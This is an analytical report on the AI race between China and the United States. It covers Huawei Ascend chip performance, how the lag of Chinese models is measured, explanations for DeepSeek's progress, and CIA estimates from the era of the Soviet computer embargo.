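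Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI wrote that Huawei's CANN was still years behind Nvidia's CUDA and that Chinese developers choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, called Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They had tested a 950PR and were writing shortly after DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the low-level programs that its models depend on. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028 or even 2027.

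Part of the disagreement is over which users' software matters. A researcher trying out an unusual design needs tools that work for almost anything, and CUDA is still far ahead there. A company serving one popular model to millions of people needs a few extremely well-tuned programs, which DeepSeek and Huawei can write together and other companies can then copy. For example, the *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* documentation page for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, gives tuned settings for running that model on Ascends. Since a few large companies do most of the serving in China, Shan and Patel's evidence is probably a better guide to how well most Ascends will perform, at least outside research.

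Huawei has also made the 950 easier to program by using scarce die area to support CUDA's style of programming, which earlier Ascends did not support. AI may reduce CUDA's advantage too. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software that AI wrote for both Ascends and H100s, although the models this software trained on Ascends had at most about a billion parameters. Leading models have hundreds of times as many, and most of the difficulty of training them comes from coordinating thousands of chips.

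### Evidence from serving

In the most detailed published measurements, Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on Ascend 910Cs, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to write answers. They compared their results with others' published figures for Nvidia chips.

| System | Prompt tokens per second, per chip | Answer tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's software on the 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| SGLang on the H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
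| DeepSeek on the H800, average in live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek on the H800, test run | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C ran both jobs at about 90% of the H100's speed, although its peak arithmetic speed is only 76% of the H100's. Huawei presents this as greater efficiency, because the 910C processed more tokens relative to its arithmetic speed. That comparison is fair for reading prompts, but writing answers depends more on memory bandwidth. The 910C has almost as much memory bandwidth as the H100, so dividing by arithmetic speed makes it look better than it should.

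Tests by DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, gave the 910C only about 60% of an H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman. The chips' specifications imply 76%, and Huawei's own test gave 90%. Huawei's software was probably better by the time of that test, and its engineers had tuned it for the one model they ran. They also compared their results with Nvidia results that other people had produced with older software.

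Zuo and colleagues also tested individual operations. On R1's attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, an Ascend die reached 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and an H800 reached 67%. When memory was the limit, the figures were 84% and 90%. A single Ascend die therefore uses nearly as much of its potential as an Nvidia chip does, so any large loss must come from making many chips work together.

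Running R1 on the 910C could also have made it less accurate. The chip cannot handle the eight-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models, so Zuo and colleagues converted R1 to eight-bit whole numbers. On 16 benchmarks the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service. For instance, it got 71.7% of a set of difficult science questions right, against 71.8% for DeepSeek's service.

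Throughput also depends heavily on how fast each user needs a response. A 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second when each user could wait up to 50 milliseconds per token. With a 15-millisecond limit, it could serve only eight users at a time instead of 96, and it generated 538 tokens a second. A manufacturer can more than triple its headline figure by choosing a slower service, so a throughput figure means little without the time limit and the model used.

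Several recent company claims have this weakness. The Chinese developer MiniMax said that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second on each Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on the GB300 (Downing, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 2026). The 950DT has half the GB300's memory bandwidth, so the match probably owes a lot to M4, which moves its KV cache onto solid-state drives to save HBM. Huawei says that the 950PR gives about 2.87 times the H20's performance in serving (Uko, *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, 2026). That is close to the ratio of their peak arithmetic speeds, about 3.4, which suggests that Huawei tested mostly prompt reading, where the H20's fast memory is little help. Huawei's smaller rival Iluvatar CoreX published tests in which its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on tasks that Iluvatar CoreX had selected (DIGITIMES,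 *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests*, 2026).

DeepSeek's December 2026 statement is stronger evidence because it concerns paying customers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the company published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware and said that Ascend 950s were already carrying substantial live traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half received the first token of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and each user then got about 138 tokens a second.

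The 98,000 tokens make the chips look faster than they are. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input from earlier requests, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), so the Ascends had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. Flash is also a much lighter model than DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro. DeepSeek reported income of 118 yuan (roughly $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 叶's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). At that rate a chip would earn back Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 in about seven weeks of continuous work, before any other costs. But customers also pay for stored tokens, so the income reflects DeepSeek's caching and prices as much as the hardware.

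DeepSeek's statement shows that Ascend 950s can run a popular service quickly and, by its own account, profitably. But DeepSeek did not say how many Ascends it was using or how the same model performs on Nvidia chips, which its code also supports, so the statement doesn't show how much work an Ascend does relative to an Nvidia chip. Cunningham's model estimates that the GB300 does 2.9 to 3.3 times as much serving work as the 950DT, between the twofold gap in bandwidth and the fivefold gap in arithmetic. It also estimates that the two chips use about the same energy per token, while the older 910C uses three times as much as the 950DT. Shan and colleagues have promised to run Huawei's and Nvidia's chips through the same test, which would be much better evidence than these figures.

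### Evidence from training

The record in training is thinner, and companies have supplied most of it.

| Case | Chips | Outcome | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R2, 2025 | Ascends, number unknown | No completed run; DeepSeek went back to Nvidia | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | About 6,000 Ascends | Ran at 30% utilisation | Huawei |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0, 2026 | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Completed | Meituan |
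| DeepSeek's V4, 2026 | Ascends, number unknown | Some part of training | Reuters, cited by Cunningham |
| DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, 2026 | Ascend 950s, number unknown | Serves live users; no claim about training | DeepSeek |

DeepSeek's failure is significant because Huawei had sent its own engineers to help and had a strong incentive to make the run succeed. But in the same year, Huawei reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascends. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that its engineers raised utilisation by 58.7% to 30.0%, which implies that they started at about 19%. The most likely explanation for the different results is that Huawei's specialists could train a large model they had designed around the chips, while an outside developer with its own design could not. If so, the obstacle was mainly software and experience, which improve faster than factories do.

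Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, made a much bigger claim in June 2026. It said that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether the numbers fit together:

1. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter and 35 trillion tokens of training text, the run needed about 10²⁵ operations.
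2. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and points to the older Ascend 910B, or something like it, with 64 gigabytes.
3. A 910B has a 16-bit peak of about 376 trillion operations a second. At Pangu's 30% utilisation, 50,000 of them would need about 20 days.
4. Allowing for breakdowns and restarts, Cunningham estimates 33 days.

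The claim is therefore plausible, but the check cannot confirm it because Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or chip failure rate. The calculation also uses a utilisation figure from a cluster an eighth of the size, and utilisation usually falls as clusters grow. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips can complete a very large run, though the resulting model scores well behind the leaders on outside benchmarks.

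In V4's case, the word "training" is ambiguous because it covers two stages. Developers first pre-train a model on trillions of tokens of text, which is the step that needs a huge, tightly connected cluster. They then refine it, largely by having it produce enormous numbers of answers and scoring them. Producing answers is the same work as serving users, and separate groups of chips can share it. Huawei did not say which stage used its chips, and Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on them.

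Ascends can also help with training by taking over inference from other chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at China's CCID institute, told 科技日报 that DeepSeek's December release could likewise free high-end chips for developing new models. A forecaster who leaves Ascends out of the training total because they rarely pre-train models will therefore underestimate how much China can train.

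Cunningham's estimate that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend is harder to accept. Cunningham bases it partly on a training run the size of the one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. By Cunningham's calculation, this run would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and, in theory, about five on the same number of GB300s. Finishing in five days would require each GB300 to sustain about 1.1 quadrillion operations a second, nearly half its 16-bit peak.

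At least one developer has got much less out of Nvidia's hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for pre-training on B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, the GB300s would need about 12 days and the ratio would fall to roughly four to one. Perhaps Cunningham assumed that the GB300s would train with eight-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed. But the 950DT can use them too, which would cut its time to about 25 days and make the ratio five to one.

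These corrections rest on a single Nvidia run, and utilisation figures from different developers are not strictly comparable. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's SuperPoDs, counts only part of the attention arithmetic that some others count in full. It also divides by a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second instead of the published figure of about 376 trillion for one die of a 910C, which alone would raise the reported utilisation by 6%. Huawei's 30% is also the best result of a specialist team on a moderate number of chips. Four or five to one is a reasonable estimate when an Ascend run goes well. Eight to ten may be closer for a developer doing it for the first time, and the run may not finish at all, as with DeepSeek's attempt in 2025.

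A national total in H100e is also misleading for training, because it adds up chips that cannot easily be used to train the same model. Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX and other Chinese makers use different software, networks and number formats, and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips. The smaller makers' chips can still run experiments and serve users, which leaves more of Huawei's Ascends for the main training run.

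That run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, because the developer also has to test designs and data and refine the result. Cunningham estimates that a programme on the scale of K3 would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. It would need between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

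## How far behind the models are and why

Chinese developers have several times less computing power than their American rivals, but their best models trail by only months. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about one to nine months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

### Months and points

The lag on any given day is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score:

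lag = today's date − date on which the leader first reached the follower's best score

A gap in points compares the two sides' scores on the same day. It is easier to calculate, but converting it into time requires knowing how fast the leader is improving.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The table shows both measures for seven models, each the highest-scoring Chinese model when it came out, using the index as of September 2026.

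| Chinese model | Released | Score | Points behind the best American model | First American model to reach that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
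| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

In 2024, a three-point gap behind the leading American models was a lag of 14 months. By the spring of 2026 the gap was eight points but the lag was five months, because the American models were improving faster. They had gained about six points a year until developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and about 14 a year after that. A commentator could therefore truthfully report that the gap had grown, measured in points, or shrunk, measured in months.

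The two measures can give different lags for the same models in the same months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models were eight points behind on average, or about seven months at 14 points a year. But when Epoch AI matched the models directly, it got an average lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as a match. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as a match. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the estimated lag to six months.

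The remaining month comes partly from rounding and partly from assuming steady progress. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top American score rose about 16 points a year, and at that rate eight points take just under six months.

Kimi K2.5's lag depends heavily on the rule used to measure it. Under the strict rule, the lag was 5.7 months, because GPT-5 had passed its score in August 2025. If GPT-5 and the slightly better GPT-5 Pro count as equal to Kimi K2.5, the lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release in November and falls to 2.3 months. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind the open models were, and four is closer to the smallest lag consistent with the data.

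### What the measurements found

Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models on every day from 2023 to late 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. American models led the index throughout, and Chinese models lagged by seven months on average. The lag peaked at 14 months just before a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, and never fell below four. The one-month lag for DeepSeek-R1 in the table above is shorter than that minimum, probably because Epoch AI has since revised its scores and release dates.

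CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its staff ran nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the list in advance, so they could not pick whichever tests made the model look bad. Developers could not have trained on two of the nine, because the questions were not public. CAISI then used a method from school testing, which treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question:

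probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single capability rating. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% to 79% on private abstract puzzles.

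DeepSeek had published benchmarks on which V4 Pro roughly matched two-month-old American models. Its technical report put the lag at three to six months, according to Lawfare. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the news site The Decoder, suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It also noted that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one.

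Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind. They place V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old at the time. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on the same index and was five months behind. CAISI's estimate is therefore probably good for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole.

The smallest-looking gap is Stanford's 2.7%, which Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cited as a reason to call the two countries' models neck and neck. The figure stands for a 39-point lead on Arena, which uses the Elo scale from chess. On that scale the predicted win rate is

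1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

which is a real but small advantage.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by a rating of about 1,450, so it depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged but cut the percentage to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to almost 9%.

Other percentages also can't be converted into months or safely compared with one another. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3% by October.

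### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that revived the argument that China had caught up. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, although all three rival models were then less than two months old.

The blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, and that none tested hacking, biology or long documents. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The choice of benchmarks changed the estimated gap by three or four months for the same model in the same week.

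Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 gives a lag of 4.4 months, but its 90% range runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be seven months at the bottom of that range and less than three at the top, so a change of a month or so between two models is within the margin of error.

The gap is larger in hacking. In their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had been the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier.

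That comparison doesn't give a lag in months, but AISI had already measured one for GLM-5.2. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 70 short hacking tasks the model was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model seven months old. In its trends report, AISI said the lag for open models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

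### Why chips trail by years

The same definition of lag applies to chips. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950PR was still weaker than Nvidia's 2022 H100. By that measure, Chinese chips are more than three years behind and are not catching up, while Chinese models are about five months behind.

One reason, which Heim gave, is that training a single model takes very little of a country's computing power. Kimi K3 probably took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which about 10,000 H100s could do in three months at 30% utilisation. China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, so the run would occupy less than half a percent of them.

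Reaching a given capability level also takes less computation once someone else has reached it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, and scored seven points higher at the end of 2024. A follower that starts a year later can use better methods and data to reach the same target with fewer chips. Followers in chipmaking get no similar advantage, because a factory without EUV machines cannot make the denser chips, however well its engineers understand them.

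### Testing the explanations on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It nearly matched OpenAI's o1, and people had heard that it cost almost nothing to train. Just Security recalled a year later that many commentators had called it a "Sputnik moment" for American AI, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

By Epoch AI's scores, the lag had already shrunk before R1 came out. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was about three months behind in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 was about three and a half months behind in December. Anyone still relying on the 14-month lag of May 2024 would have expected a Chinese model as good as R1 in early 2026, about a year later than it came. Epoch AI's scores are retrospective and uncertain by several points, but the benchmark results behind them were mostly available at the time, so R1 was much less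 surprising to people who tracked models than to people who counted chips.

Projecting R1's lag forward would also have failed. Ten months later China's best model was almost seven months behind again.

**Efficient training** explains a good deal. The quoted cost of $5.6 million covers the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, but not experiments, salaries or the chips. It is plausible for that run, since 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at 30% utilisation take about three million hours on an H800, or about $6 million at $2 an hour.

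Chinese developers have continued to economize on computing. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that they had found ways to cut the computing needed for the attention step by a factor of ten. In mid-2025 Alibaba and OpenAI released open models trained with nearly the same amount of computing, and Alibaba's scored four points higher. But OpenAI had designed its model to be small and had little reason to give away its best methods.

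More efficient training probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's progress. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a seventh of GPT-5's training computing and nearly matched its score eight and a half months later. For better training alone to explain this, the computing needed for a given score would have to fall about 15-fold a year. Either the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is too high, or DeepSeek got some of its model's ability in other ways.

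**Published methods** gave everyone the same foundations, including the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. They explain less about R1, because OpenAI never published how it trained o1. But DeepSeek did have proof that the approach worked, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1. Knowing which approach works saves a follower many failed experiments, and this advantage is the hardest for a government to take away.

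**Distillation** means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, called it "the core" of the companies' strategy and dated it to 2024, so it could have helped DeepSeek's R1. The agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

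The accusers have their own interests. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai pointed out that Anthropic had used its announcement to argue for chip controls. How much the exchanges helped is also unclear. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to pre-train a large model. That is far too little to replace pre-training but plenty for the refinement stage, where a small amount of very good material can teach a model to reason or use tools.

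R1 is hard to explain mainly by distillation, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could copy its answers more easily than its method. Kimi K3 fits that explanation better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a reason for the model's weakness at hacking. American companies block most hacking requests in their public models, which would leave Moonshot with few good examples to copy. But Moonshot may not have tried to train that skill, and its choice of benchmarks suggests it was not a priority.

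Foreign chips were essential to R1, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek also went back to Nvidia for V4 after a failed attempt with Ascend chips caused a long delay.

**Tuning models to benchmarks** makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones. Replacing the tests DeepSeek chose with CAISI's raised V4 Pro's estimated lag from two months to eight. But tuning cannot explain all of R1's achievement, because R1's score combines results from many tests. Customers' behaviour also suggests that tuning is not the whole explanation. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost.

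People usually answer any claim that China has caught up by pointing to unreleased models. OpenAI had announced its next model, o3, a month before R1 came out but did not release it until April 2025. Counting o3 would have widened the gap in January 2025 from three points to about seven. It would not have changed the lag, because o1 had reached R1's level first.

The same is true of Kimi K3. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, from 24 February 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro publicly passed K3's score on 5 March, so counting Mythos from the day staff got it adds only nine days to K3's lag. scaling01 guesses that American companies' longer safety testing before release generally hides about another month of the lag.

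Unreleased models matter more for a forecast, because the lag looks backward and a government worried about Mythos wants to know when China will have something as good. scaling01 calls the time between Mythos and a Chinese equivalent the forward-looking gap, and estimated it by projecting Chinese developers' trends to the estimated Mythos score. The central estimates were 8.6 months after Mythos for Moonshot, 8.8 for Z.ai and 11 for China's overall trend, all about twice K3's backward-looking lag. The two measures would agree if the follower improved as fast as the leader and both improved smoothly, but Mythos was a sudden jump.

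Several factors explain R1. The best established are the small size of a training run, efficient methods, American chips and a rival that had already shown what was possible. Distillation probably helped, but nobody outside the companies can estimate well how much. Several of these advantages depend on access to American products, and Washington is trying to cut off both the chips and the model outputs used for distillation.

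### What a shortage costs besides the best model

Much of the computing behind a new model goes to experiments, so a developer with few chips can pursue fewer ideas. Lawfare cites a Chinese blogger's report that DeepSeek kept V4 text-only because it was short of computing power and cash. Brookings also describes Chinese start-ups as limited by both chips and money, which makes it hard to blame export controls for the whole shortage.

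Running fewer experiments may also be why no Chinese model has yet led Epoch AI's index. Following methods that others have found takes less computing, so the computing gap should hurt most when a developer has to find new ones itself. This is an inference, because companies do not publish their failed experiments.

The computing shortage is easier to see in the number of users a company can serve than in its prices. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it lacked the computing to serve them, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's digest of foreign news. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Low prices make Chinese models attractive, but they don't supply the chips needed to produce more tokens.

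A weaker model and a shortage of chips both limit a country's use of agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the best American model did so in seven. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. If failed and successful attempts both use the full allowance, K3 needs about a billion tokens for each success and the American model about 143 million. So a country whose model is a few months behind may need seven times as many tokens to finish a hard job, and it has fewer chips to produce them. The difference disappears on easy jobs, which both models nearly always finish.

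### Whether the lag is growing

The evidence points in different directions:

| Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, open models at hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI's scores, best Chinese model at release | 6.7 months (November 2025) | 4.4 months (July 2026) |

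Only the first row shows an increase, and it is a single month. The Decoder reported that CAISI's trend lines were diverging, but those lines measure capability in points, and a gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. scaling01's trend lines for Epoch AI's index never cross, while the same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index projects that China will overtake the United States in late 2027. The second projection deserves little trust because it extrapolates from a few months of rapid gains on tests that developers can train for. Through the summer of 2026, the lag was probably steady at around five months or shrinking slightly.

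The evidence from autumn is harder to interpret. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation. All three pressures grew during 2026.

A nine-month lag would not by itself show that the sanctions were working. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. No Chinese model had beaten K3's score by the middle of August. If none had done so by early December, the lag would have reached nine months simply because that much time had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March.

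A better test is the next strong Chinese release. If American models have kept to Epoch AI's fitted trend, a Chinese model released in early December would need a score of about 163 to be five months behind. A score of 160 would put it almost eight months behind, and would be the first good sign that the restrictions had begun slowing progress in the best Chinese models as well as limiting how many people can use them.

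## Earlier embargoes on computers and chips

The United States and its allies withheld computing hardware from rivals long before the present controls, and some forecasts from those years can be checked against later records. These cases are easier to judge if three outcomes are dated separately. The first is a working sample, meaning one chip or machine that does its job. The second is production in quantity, when factories can make enough chips or machines for the people who need them, at a tolerable yield. The third is parity, which means matching what the leader sells at the time, and the leader's products keep improving. Commentators have often announced parity when they saw a working sample, while officials have pointed to the lack of parity when a rival was already producing in quantity.

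### The Soviet Union copies IBM

From 1949, a committee of Western governments known as CoCom kept a common list of goods, including advanced computers, that its members restricted for sale to the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers built good computers of their own, but in many incompatible models, so a program written for one usually would not run on another. IBM solved the same problem in 1964 with System/360, a family of computers of different speeds that all ran the same software.

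In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended that a new national computer family, called Ryad ("row"), adopt the 360's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. The main aim was to use IBM's software. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the commission, told officials in 1969 that Soviet software was roughly where American software had been in 1960. Some designers wanted to switch to a similar American design that Siemens and the British company ICL made under licence, because the Europeans were ready to help. According to Przhijalkovskiy, in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, others replied that IBM's system was better developed and that the country could get the software even under the embargo. The supporters of IBM's design, including Przhijalkovskiy, won, and he became Ryad's chief designer in 1977.

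Copying IBM's architecture gave the Soviet Union a design to work toward, but its factories still had to make the parts. East German engineers copied IBM more closely. They dismantled and measured its equipment, spent at least 7,000 man-years on the work, and built a computer that ran an unmodified IBM operating system. Soviet designers adapted the architecture to their own components, so most IBM programs needed changes before they would run. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) compared Ryad models with their design goals and found that they had only about a quarter of the planned memory.

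Polish engineers built a Ryad computer, the ES-1032, with circuits from the American company Texas Instruments. The Soviet equivalents performed half as well, so the comparison is a good, though unplanned, test of how much the embargo reduced performance.

| Model | Operations a second | Floor space | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1032 (Poland, American circuits) | 180,000 | 80 m² | 23 kVA |
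| ES-1033 (Soviet circuits) | 200,000 | 120 m² | 40 kVA |

The Polish machine fitted its processor and memory into one cabinet, while the Soviet ones needed three. Both followed the same architecture, and Przhijalkovskiy concluded that only the components could explain the difference, although the Poles had also used better circuit boards and newer memory. The Soviet defence ministry forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, so Soviet designers could not have followed the Polish example even if they had found a supplier. That part of the shortage was the Soviet Union's own decision, like Beijing's refusal of the H200.

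### Counting Soviet computers

In 1977 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had made about 1,370 Ryad computers during the 1971–75 five-year plan. Eastern European production brought the total to about 1,700. A senior Soviet planning official had hinted in 1971 at 12,000 to 15,000, so the program produced little more than a tenth of what its managers seemed to expect. A plan is a weak basis for a forecast, and the largest item in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output also began as a production target.

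Even the CIA's low figure was too high. Przhijalkovskiy later published production by model, and his figures total 1,025 machines for the same years, including Bulgaria's. He had led the program, so he had no obvious reason to understate its output. Much of the error came from the CIA's method. American visitors to the Minsk plant had judged that it could make 400 to 500 computers a year, and the estimate for 1975 assumed that nearly all of that capacity went to one model, the ES-1020. The CIA's figures imply about 830 ES-1020s by the end of 1975, but according to Przhijalkovskiy, Soviet and Bulgarian factories never made more than 755 in total.

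The CIA's forecast for 1980, by contrast, was too low. It said that 5,000 Ryads might be in use in the Soviet Union by then. Factories built another 5,195 between 1976 and 1980, including 3,300 of a faster version of the ES-1020. Allowing for exports and for imports from East Germany, the Soviet Union probably had about 6,000. The forecast was respectable for a closed country, but the CIA had overcounted past production and underestimated growth, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

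Output in machines then stopped growing. Multiplying the number of each model by its rated speed gives a different picture:

| Period | Ryads built | Combined speed (million operations a second) | Average per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 1,025 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1976–80 | 5,195 | 740 | 0.14 |
| 1981–85 | 5,465 | 2,430 | 0.44 |
| 1986–90 | 5,231 | 6,470 | 1.24 |

These totals are rough because they omit a few hundred machines of minor models and rely on the speeds the designers reported. But they show that the computing power produced every five years roughly tripled while the number of machines stayed flat. An analyst who counted only machines would have concluded that the Soviet computer industry had stagnated after 1980.

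### The lag in years

The CIA also estimated the Soviet lag in years, and its estimates varied with how it defined the lag. In 1977 it said that Soviet computing was roughly ten years behind, a figure that reflected how well the Soviet Union used its computers as well as when it first made them. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) put the lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years for the same period. That is the time between IBM's first System/360 delivery in 1965 and the start of Ryad production in 1972.

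The fullest assessment was the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which compared the dates when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead | What the CIA added |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years | Several more years if production volume and quality count |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | Soviet output probably 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the 60 million chips shipped in the non-Communist world in 1983 |
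| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years | Several more years for volume and quality |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years | About four more years for volume, quality and value for money |
| Large multi-user software | 5–10 years | A stolen copy could close a particular gap at once |
| High-performance disks | About 10 years | Likely to hold back every large Soviet computer |
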